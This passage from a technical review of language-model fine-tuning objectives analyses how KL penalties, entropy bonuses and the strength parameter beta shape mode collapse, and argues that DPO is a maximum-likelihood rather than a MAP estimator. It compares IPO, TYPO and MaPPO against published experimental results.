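- The 6.9-billion model was stable at 10⁻⁷ but not at 10⁻⁶.

The entropy bonus tended to rise during the failed runs and fall during the stable ones. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy more as its answers become less probable. In terms of priors, the entropy bonus does have a restoring force, but towards random strings rather than the reference model.

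With the sign of the bonus reversed, so that it favoured low entropy, the 1-billion model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. This suggests that the entropy bonus had contributed to the failure. No coefficient gave the 2.8-billion model a stable improvement, and limiting the size of each update did not fix that model's maximum-entropy training either.

The comparison changes the strength of the prior as well as its shape. Dividing by length makes a coefficient of 0.5 act on a 50-token summary like a coefficient of 0.01, a fifth of the KL coefficient, so some of the instability may come from weak regularisation. Each configuration also had only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst could be chance. The experiments do show that an entropy bonus cannot simply replace the KL penalty when the other settings stay similar.

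A uniform prior causes less trouble when the training texts are fixed. SimPO, a method that fits a policy to preference pairs without a reference model, can be derived from the maximum-entropy objective by adding length normalisation and a target margin between the two answers, as Çağatan and Akgün show. SimPO often works well in practice. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the dataset and the margin partly replace the reference model, since training never rewards the policy for strings outside the dataset. SimPO was still sensitive to the learning rate in their tests, where the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised at 10⁻⁶ and did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

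### How β turns reward gaps into odds

The previous section's formula for the odds of C against A under the target also shows what the strength of the prior does. For any two answers a and b, it is

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r_a − r_b)/β).

Answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, as B and C did with binary rewards. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

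When β is small, a slightly higher reward can make one answer far more likely than another. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the higher-reward answer becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. Entropy bonuses have the same effect, because the exponential factor doesn't depend on the prior.

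Setting the ratio to 1 gives the β at which two answers are equally likely:

β = (r_a − r_b) / (log π_ref(b) − log π_ref(a)).

In the running example, the most likely answer is A when β is above 1/log 2 (1.44), B when β is between 1/log 3 (0.91) and 1.44, and C when β is below 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. According to the formula, the preferred output should change at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

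### The argument that the objective asks for collapse

Korbak and colleagues attributed mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few answers, to maximising reward without a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the optimal policy under the penalised objective is often collapsed too. They count a target distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has high probability. Common settings fail this standard even with perfect optimisation. If rewards vary and β is small, the highest-reward answer gets nearly all the probability. If all correct answers have the same reward, as in mathematics with a checker, those most probable under the reference model stay dominant at any β.

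*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy regularisation prevent mode collapse, in the sense that π* gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. This is consistent with the result above, because a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is above zero but too small for anyone ever to see the answer. The guarantee therefore has little practical value when β is small.

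Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The abstract of *Beyond Mode Collapse* (ICML 2026) attributes lost diversity to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of reverse KL, its tendency to settle on one cluster of good answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also see the standard reverse KL as part of the problem. They report that fine-tuned models often become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

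GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the familiar contrast between reverse and forward KL applies mainly when the policy is too inflexible to reach its target. Penalising the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) gives a different target,

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the running example at β = 1, this gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference ratio, so changing the direction of the penalty doesn't help the rare ones.

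Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The added term makes all good answers equally likely by cancelling the differences in their probability under the reference model. In the running example with τ = 1 and β = 0.1, B is the anchor, and B and C each have a probability of almost exactly 0.5. In Bayesian terms, MARA makes the prior flat over good answers and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Differences in reward above the threshold also have no effect, so C's extra unit of reward does not raise its probability.

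GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts and scored with a second reward model not used in training, the scores were 1.32 for GRPO, 1.45 for MARA with reverse KL and 1.60 for MARA with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct answers also rose slightly, but a measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecule generators. The theory predicts large changes in the target, so these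 modest gains suggest that the target was not the only limit on diversity.

### What happens before training reaches the target

The test with 1s and 2s also shows a gap in the argument. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can explain complete collapse only if that ratio was already extreme. Most collapsed runs ended on 1, which the starting model preferred, but the target cannot explain any run that ended on 2.

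Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. They study plain reward maximisation in an idealised setting, where the policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for each answer and follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The score of answer i then rises at the rate p_i·a_i, so

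d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

An answer's own probability multiplies its update, so the more common of two equally good answers gains faster. Suppose B and C in the running example both have reward 1 and A has reward 0. The average reward starts at 0.4, so B and C both have an advantage of 0.6. But B's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and C's at only 0.06. If we follow the equation until A has fallen to 1%, B has reached 95% and C has fallen to 4%. Their ratio has gone from 3 to 24, although they are equally good and a KL-regularised target would have kept it at 3.

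The paper's abstract describes a simpler law, in which the log ratio changes in proportion to the reward difference. Under that law, B and C would keep their ratio. The theorem supports the stronger claim about equal rewards.

Adding a fixed KL penalty to this objective gives training a resting point instead of just slowing the collapse. With the penalty, the same equation holds if we replace each reward with r − β·log(π/π_ref), the modified reward from the previous section. This modified reward is the same for every answer at π*, so the policy stops changing there. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under the original objective and regard KL penalties as only opposing the pressure towards it, which understates the penalty's effect.

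On both accounts, the objective causes the problem, and better exploration alone won't fix it. They also lead to the same result when β is small and rewards differ, because the KL-regularised target then puts nearly all its probability on one answer. They differ for equally good answers, where plain reward maximisation amplifies an initial imbalance and the KL-regularised target preserves it. In a real run with a very weak penalty, most of the damage from amplification could occur long before the policy gets near the target.

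Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. This removes the advantage that outcomes get from already being likely, so the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward. In the original running example, A, B and C end up with probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

This target depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward changes the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, although both sets of rewards fit preference data equally well. The method therefore suits rewards with a meaningful zero, such as those from a correctness check, better than rewards learned from comparisons.

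One experiment shows how a prior over sequences differs from a prior over results. An agent moved through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards, with 35 paths leading to the first and 7 to the second. A uniform prior over paths makes the first endpoint five times as likely as the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus far exceeded that ratio, reaching the first endpoint nearly 100% of the time, while inverse probability scaling continued to reach both.

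They also fine-tuned language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model must propose many different hypotheses consistent with the same evidence. Their method recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid hypotheses in the three domains, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO, even though both used a KL penalty. These gains depend on good estimates of how often each outcome occurs. In the first domain, recovery fell to 18% when they estimated the frequencies from only four samples per prompt.

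The molecule results are harder to interpret. In one task, REINVENT found a single molecule above the lower reward threshold and inverse probability scaling found 1,478. But REINVENT found more than 5,000 in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of that task, so the set-ups must differ considerably.

### When the reference model is overconfident

A uniform prior spreads probability too widely over possible texts, but a reference model can also concentrate it too heavily on a few. If the running example's reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001, the target at β = 1 would assign 97% probability to A, the worst answer.

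Rudner and colleagues studied this problem in simulated robots. Developers in this field often fit a reference policy to expert demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards it. The reference policy usually gives a Gaussian distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the trained policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for a one-dimensional action is

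KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means are 0.5 apart. The penalty is 12.5 if σ₀ is also 0.1, but about 1,300 if σ₀ is 0.01. The gradients also grow in proportion to 1/σ₀², so training can become unstable.

Such small values occur in practice. Fitting a neural network by maximum likelihood makes it match the demonstrations but doesn't keep its variance high elsewhere. In a door-opening task with a robot hand, the network's variance collapsed to nearly zero in situations far from any demonstration, so the penalty was strongest where the reference policy had the least data to support it.

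Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference policy's mean and changed only its variance, between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower variances, the penalties and gradients grew sharply and the trained policies earned less reward. Setting a minimum variance does not solve the problem, because the penalty still pulls the trained policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar situations.

They solved this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In the door task, they gave several reference policies the same mean, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained using a neural network's variance succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained using the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Since the means were identical, the difference must come from how confident the prior was in each situation.

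For language models, the penalty on an answer grows with log(1/π_ref), which rises much more slowly than 1/σ₀², so the problem should be milder. But the basic weakness remains, because a KL penalty does not distinguish a confident probability based on thousands of examples from one based on poor extrapolation.

A prior's shape can also matter in ways the exact optimum doesn't predict. In *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, Wang (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on the shapes of a small molecule. The models worked in a compressed space whose prior was either a single Gaussian, which squeezed distinct shapes together, or a mixture of Gaussians, which kept them apart. With the single Gaussian, fine-tuning lost some of the shapes once β fell below 0.224. With the mixture, β could fall to 0.003 without this loss. The exact optimum predicts no such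 advantage, and Wang attributes nearly all of the 71-fold gap to limited models and training.

### Sharpening the prior instead of using a reward

An entropy bonus flattens the reference model's distribution. Distribution sharpening does the opposite: it raises the probabilities to a power α above 1 and renormalises them, which makes likely answers even more likely. At α = 2, the probabilities in the running example change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sharpening can help only when the model's most likely answers tend to be right. Some researchers suspect that it accounts for much of what reinforcement learning achieves in reasoning models.

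Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two on mathematics problems. They put sharpening and reward into one family of targets,

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_base is the model before fine-tuning and r is 1 for a correct answer. Without the reward, only sharpening remains. They also trained models simply to maximise log π_base, the extreme case in which the policy seeks the single most probable text.

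On MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 58.3% correctly before fine-tuning and 66.9% after training on the reward alone. With extreme sharpening, it reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 38.2% to 1.9%. The sharpening objective kept improving throughout, so the problem was the objective rather than a failure to optimise it.

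This happened because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the most probable texts are often very short. A sharpened prior is therefore biased toward short texts, the opposite of a uniform prior's bias. When Mittal and colleagues computed probabilities over texts of a fixed length, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

Sharpening did better as a way of choosing answers from an unchanged model. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by extending several partial answers at once, scored 69.2% with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, slightly more than training on the reward did. It helped little on the harder 2024 AIME, where Qwen3-4B scored 29.5% before fine-tuning, 30.0% with beam search and 40.9% after training on the reward. Reward training also raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts, from 45.6%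 to 66.7%, so it does not always reduce what a model can find in several attempts.

A badly shaped prior did more damage when it was stronger. With a sharpened prior (α = 4), Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.4% on MATH-500 at β = 0.01 and 65.6% at β = 0.0001. With an unsharpened prior, the same reduction in β raised its score only from 64.0% to 66.9%. These results come from small models on mathematics with a reliable checker, where a developer loses little by letting the reward dominate.

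## What direct preference optimisation estimates

The formula for the target distribution gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO inverts the formula, treating any policy as optimal for some reward, and looks for the policy whose reward best explains the preference data. DPO therefore estimates a reward, and calling it Bayesian only makes sense if its loss contains a prior over rewards, which the standard loss lacks.

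### From the target distribution to the loss

Taking logarithms of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The second contains Z, which nobody can compute for a language model. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt,

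r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β·log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

and log Z has cancelled. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace the unknown π* with the policy they are training, and minimise the average negative log probability of the choices that people made:

L(π) = −E[log σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))].

In the running example at β = 1, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and their reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their implicit rewards are therefore −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z = 0.77. The gaps between the rewards are unchanged, so the implicit rewards predict the same choices by the rater as the original rewards do.

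Gradient descent on this loss pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down, with a weight of β times the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. If training starts at the reference model, all implicit rewards are initially zero, so every pair starts with a weight of β/2. The weight shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

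### Rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of them DPO finds. In the running example, (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−0.77, 0.23, 1.23) are all equivalent.

Rafailov et al. (2023) prove that every class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains a reward of the form β·log(π/π_ref). This is the member whose normalising constant Z is 1, and subtracting β·log Z from any other member gives it. The choice of reference model and β therefore determines which member of the class DPO uses, but does not rule out any class. A flexible enough policy can represent any set of reward gaps, however large, and the formula does not make any set more plausible than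 another.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that real networks have limited parameters, so their implicit rewards are only a subset of all reward functions. The true reward may lie outside this subset, and DPO can then find only the reward in the subset that best fits the comparisons in the dataset. This restriction acts somewhat like a prior, but it comes from the architecture, and nobody chose it to express a belief about preferences.

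### A maximum-likelihood estimate

Rafailov and colleagues correctly describe their loss as a maximum-likelihood objective. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer whether one searches over rewards or over the policies that correspond to them, so minimising the single DPO loss is equivalent to fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and then computing its target distribution. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this equivalence holds even if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a best-fitting reward exists.

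Suppose that the reference model's odds of B against A are 1 to 2, and that raters compare the two 100 times and prefer B 73 times. The likelihood is highest at a reward gap of log(73/27), or 0.99. At β = 1, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the reference odds by 73/27, giving 1.35 to 1. If raters instead make 10,000 comparisons and prefer B 7,300 times, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.23 to 0.02, but the policy is the same. This is because DPO does not average over the rewards that remain plausible.

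These comparisons also contain no information about C. Every policy with odds of 1.35 to 1 between B and A has the same loss, whether it gives C a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. An optimiser may well leave C's probability near its starting value, but minimising the loss does not require it.

### The maximum a posteriori claim

As the first section noted, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* presents DPO as a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate with a prior over policies proportional to exp(−β·KL(π‖π_ref)). We can test this claim by writing out the negative log-posterior for N preference pairs:

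−Σ log σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l) + β·KL(π‖π_ref) + constant.

The DPO loss contains the first term but not the second. Its reference model appears only inside σ, where it helps to define the likelihood. Unlike the standard DPO loss, the paper's own training loss has a separate KL term, so it resembles a MAP objective. But this loss averages the first term over the pairs instead of summing it. Multiplying the whole loss by N to restore the sum turns the penalty into Nβ·KL, so the corresponding prior would get stronger with every new pair, even though a prior should not depend on how much data one later collects.

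Any maximum-likelihood estimate is a MAP estimate under a flat prior. In that sense DPO has a prior on reward gaps, under which a gap of 1,000 is as plausible as a gap of 1.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. This is true of the step from rewards to policies, because the fitted policy is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. It doesn't mean the loss penalises a policy for moving far from the reference model.

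### One comparison and an infinite reward gap

The difference is easiest to see in the first section's example of a rater who compares A and B once and prefers B. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, with reference probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite reward gap, so for every β the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches zero.

A standard normal prior on the gap d keeps the estimate finite. The posterior peaks at d = 0.40, where 1 − σ(d) = d, and its mean is 0.41. The table shows the probability of B under each method after this single comparison.

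| Method | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DPO, fully optimised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO loss plus β·KL, the claimed MAP objective | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Normal prior on the gap, using the mode or the mean | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

The second and third rows would be the same if the MAP claim were correct. The third row also shows that a prior over policies can be too weak to prevent collapse. The KL divergence of a policy that always answers B is only log 3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for total certainty is 0.11, less than the gain in fit. The normal prior limits the reward gap itself, and β then controls how strongly the policy acts on that gap. (Averaging over the whole posterior can give a different policy from using its mode or mean.)

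Azar and colleagues identified this problem for preferences that are deterministic, or look deterministic in a small sample. If people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time. The estimated gap is then infinite, and the fully optimised policy never gives the other answer.

RLHF fits its reward model by the same maximum-likelihood method, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the rewards finite, although infinite rewards would fit the data best, and so the KL penalty remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection.

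### Bounded rewards and a squared loss

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preferences. They write a general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the policy generates y, some fixed distribution μ generates the competing answer y′, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and people follow the Bradley–Terry model, then Ψ turns each preference probability back into a reward gap, and the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.996 is worth about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.73.

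Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q. The reward of an answer becomes its average probability of beating an answer from μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. The target distribution is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y preferred to μ)/β).

To train on this target without reinforcement learning, let h be the log of the policy's odds between two answers minus the log of the reference model's odds. At the optimum, h equals the difference between the answers' average win probabilities, divided by β. One could fit h to that value by least squares, but the win probabilities are unknown. Azar and colleagues prove that one can use the observed label instead, which is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, because the expected loss changes only by a constant. Each pair counts once in each order, contributing (h − 1/β)² and h². Their sum is, up to a factor and a constant,

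(h − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss has its minimum at a finite h, and the minimum moves towards the reference model as β grows. The target for the implicit reward gap, β·h, is exactly 1/2 for every pair. In the single-comparison example, this gives B a probability of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.99 at the three values of β, close to the results with the normal prior.

The resemblance weakens as data accumulate. If B wins all 100 comparisons, the posterior mode under the normal prior rises to 3.4, while the IPO gap stays at 1/2. IPO protects the policy by limiting any preference's influence, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

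Because the scale is bounded, the same β also has a different effect in IPO than in RLHF. If μ is the reference model, the win probabilities of A, B and C in the running example are 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80. At β = 0.1, the IPO target gives them probabilities of 0.07, 0.31 and 0.63, similar to the RLHF target at β = 0.5.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a problem with three answers. When the data contained one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO converged to always giving the top-ranked answer at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. They also show that DPO can drive an answer's probability to zero because it never won a comparison. This second case matters more for language models, since most texts appear in a dataset once or not at all.

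*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) includes a proof that a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected answer if the reference model favours it by a factor of more than exp(1/(2β)). At β = 1 that threshold is 1.65. In the example, the reference model favours A over B by a factor of 2, which is above the threshold, so B reaches only 0.45.

### What restrains DPO in practice

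DPO would not be useful on typical data if developers trained to its theoretical optimum. Many public datasets contain one pair of answers per prompt and one label per pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that, on such data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is independent of the reference model, whatever the value of β.

When labels conflict, the reference model again influences the optimal policy. If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, that policy moves from always giving the best answer to copying the reference model as β rises from zero to infinity. Disagreement and error among raters are therefore useful, because they keep the estimated reward gaps finite. With one label per pair, noise can help only indirectly, when a network treats similar pairs alike and has to compromise between their conflicting labels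 instead of memorising each pair.

Early stopping is probably the most important restraint. Training usually starts at the reference model, and progress on a pair slows down as its weight in the gradient shrinks. In an idealised setting with one pair, one adjustable score per answer and very small steps, the implicit reward gap g after training time t satisfies

g + e^g = 1 + 2β²t.

The gap grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Reaching a gap of 5 takes 56 times as long as reaching a gap of 1, and reaching 10 takes 145 times as long as reaching 5.

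β matters in a run that stops early even if it has no effect on the final optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes its two roles. In the RLHF objective β is the coefficient on the KL penalty, whereas in the DPO loss it multiplies the change in log odds. A loss of 0.01 on a pair requires a reward gap of 4.6. At β = 1, the policy reaches this by changing the odds by a factor of about 100, but at β = 0.1 it needs a factor of about 10²⁰. A developer who stops at a given loss therefore gets a policy closer to the reference model with a larger β.

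Hu and colleagues add other restraints, including weight decay, dropout and the limited capacity of the network. They also prove that restricting the policy can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a small test, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew further apart as it increased. If DPO needs such restraints to work, its derivation from RLHF cannot fully explain why it works.

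The TYPO loss adds λ·KL(π_ref‖π) to a preference likelihood that doesn't contain the reference model. It therefore has one term for the data and another for the prior, which is the form wrongly attributed to DPO in the MAP claim. In a test with three answers and preferences generated from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, TYPO recovered those probabilities at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO collapsed onto the first answer. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether one wants the policy's probabilities to match the proportions of people's preferences.

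### How much the reference model matters

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured these effects on 7-billion-parameter language models. They trained on about 64,000 preference pairs and chose checkpoints by validation loss, a form of early stopping. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with its own, and are corrected for answer length.

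| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

With one label per pair, β would make no difference at the theoretical optimum. The large differences here suggest that the training runs stopped far from that optimum.

A DPO policy's implicit rewards can also rank two answers correctly while the policy is still more likely to give the worse one. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of the Mistral model ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. The reference model's probabilities had ranked 43.5% correctly, and the policy had not moved far enough to reverse the reference model's errors. At β = 0.005, the implicit rewards ranked 76.6% correctly and the probabilities 70.4%, but the model's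 answers had become worse. Liu and colleagues found that a small β produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, especially the one that ends an answer, so outputs became longer.

Removing the reference model makes the implicit reward β·log π. This is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, and so to assuming a uniform prior over texts. With the best β for each method, removing the reference model lowered the score from 16.25 to 12.84 and increased the average answer length from 359 to 745 tokens. A third version, which used the model's probability for the answer without the prompt as its reference, scored 13.63.

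A better reference model helped only in some combinations. With a stronger Mistral model as its reference, Mistral-7B scored 20.25, just below the reference's own 20.55. With Llama-3-70B, which scores 34.40 on its own, it reached only 15.37. Tulu-2-7B improved slightly with Llama-3-70B, to 11.17, but with the stronger Mistral model it scored 7.85, lower than before any DPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two models must be similar, since the successful references came from the same families as the models being trained, but two small models and two references are too few to establish this. The best β rose to 1 with a suitable stronger reference, so giving a good reference model more weight seems to help.

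Cho separates that weight from the scale of the reward. In *Continued musing on DPO*, he gives the reference model its own coefficient γ, so that the quantity inside σ becomes

β·log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − γ·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)).

Standard DPO sets γ = β. Cho objects that two reference models can rank answers identically but with different confidence. If we square the running example's reference probabilities, as in the sharpening example, the order stays the same but the odds of C against A fall from 1/6 to 1/36. With the same rewards and β = 1, the target odds fall from 1.23 to 0.21. Setting γ = β/2 cancels the effect of the squaring.

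When γ is between zero and β, this loss corresponds to the combination described in the previous section, with a KL penalty of strength γ and an entropy bonus of strength β − γ. It can therefore correct an overconfident prior. At γ = 0 the loss no longer uses the reference model, as in SimPO.

Cho also argues that DPO learns very little when training starts at the reference model, because its loss is already near zero. This is correct for the hinge-loss variant he uses to simplify the analysis, where the loss is zero once a pair meets a required margin. The standard loss, however, starts at log 2 on every pair, with a substantial gradient. More broadly, he suspects that DPO's success owes more to luck, tuning and early stopping than to its derivation. Hu and colleagues' theory supports him on early stopping, although Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reference model helps too.

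### Prior knowledge from a second reward model

The developers of *MaPPO* accept that DPO is maximum likelihood and try to add a prior. They take the scores that an existing reward model gives to the two answers and compute the difference Δ, which lies between 0 and 1. The new loss multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected answer by Δ:

−log σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − Δ·β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

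When Δ = 1, this is the DPO loss. When the answers are almost equally good, Δ is near zero and the loss does little to lower the probability of the rejected answer. This addresses a known side effect of DPO, in which the probabilities of both answers fall while the gap between them grows.

It is hard to interpret the added factor as a prior on rewards. The paper defines it as

(exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) / (exp(r_w) + exp(Δ·r_l)),

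which is exactly what turns the Bradley–Terry likelihood into the new loss. A prior should not depend on the label, but this expression treats the winner and the loser differently. It also approaches 1 as r_w grows, so it doesn't rule out infinite rewards, and no constant can make it integrate to 1. Finally, adding the same amount to both rewards changes the loss unless Δ = 1. The log Z term therefore no longer cancels, and the loss depends on which of several equivalent rewards one uses. MaPPO uses the one with Z = 1.

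The method also doesn't stop the reward gap from growing. For any Δ above zero and a fully flexible policy, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. The paper's example shows this with two correct solutions to a simple arithmetic problem, which scored 0.95 and 0.91 (Δ = 0.04). The table gives their log probabilities.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
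| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

DPO's implicit reward gap is about 29 at the paper's β of 0.1, with the initial model as the reference. With this gap, the Bradley–Terry model implies that a rater would choose the second solution less than once in a trillion comparisons, although the two are nearly equal in quality. The gap after MaPPO is still 28, but MaPPO did keep the preferred answer likely.

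MaPPO raised most benchmark scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0 to 38.2, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, rose from 45.5 to 59.2. With Mistral-7B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 18.2 to 30.6. The gain was only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a few scores fell slightly, including Arena-Hard for Qwen2.5-3B when training ran in several rounds. Adding MaPPO to IPO raised IPO's Arena-Hard score from 53.0 to 64.4.

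These gains show that the size of a score gap is useful information, but they are weaker evidence for MAP estimation. The same public reward model selected the best and worst of eight answers for each pair and supplied Δ, so MaPPO used graded scores where ordinary DPO used only the order. The experiments also include a rare comparison of IPO and DPO on a language model. For Qwen2.5-7B, IPO did better on Arena-Hard (53.0 against 45.5) but worse on AlpacaEval 2 (27.8 against 32.0), so its better-behaved optimum didn't bring a consistent advantage.

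### Preferences as differential information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give DPO a different Bayesian interpretation, with a prior over answers instead of rewards. They imagine an event X, such as "this text is safe", whose probability depends only on the text. Conditioning the reference model on X gives a target policy π*. Conditioning a uniform prior on X gives the differential information distribution, which is proportional to π*/π_ref. In the running example with β = 1, its probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

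They prove that if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards are β times the logarithm of this distribution, then β·log(π/π_ref) is the only form of reward, up to a constant, with which preference training recovers π*. This justifies the implicit reward without starting from the RLHF objective.

The theorem needs preferences of the right kind, and Won and colleagues describe one way to produce them. Preferred answers come from the reference model, and rejected answers come from another distribution,

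π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·(π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β.

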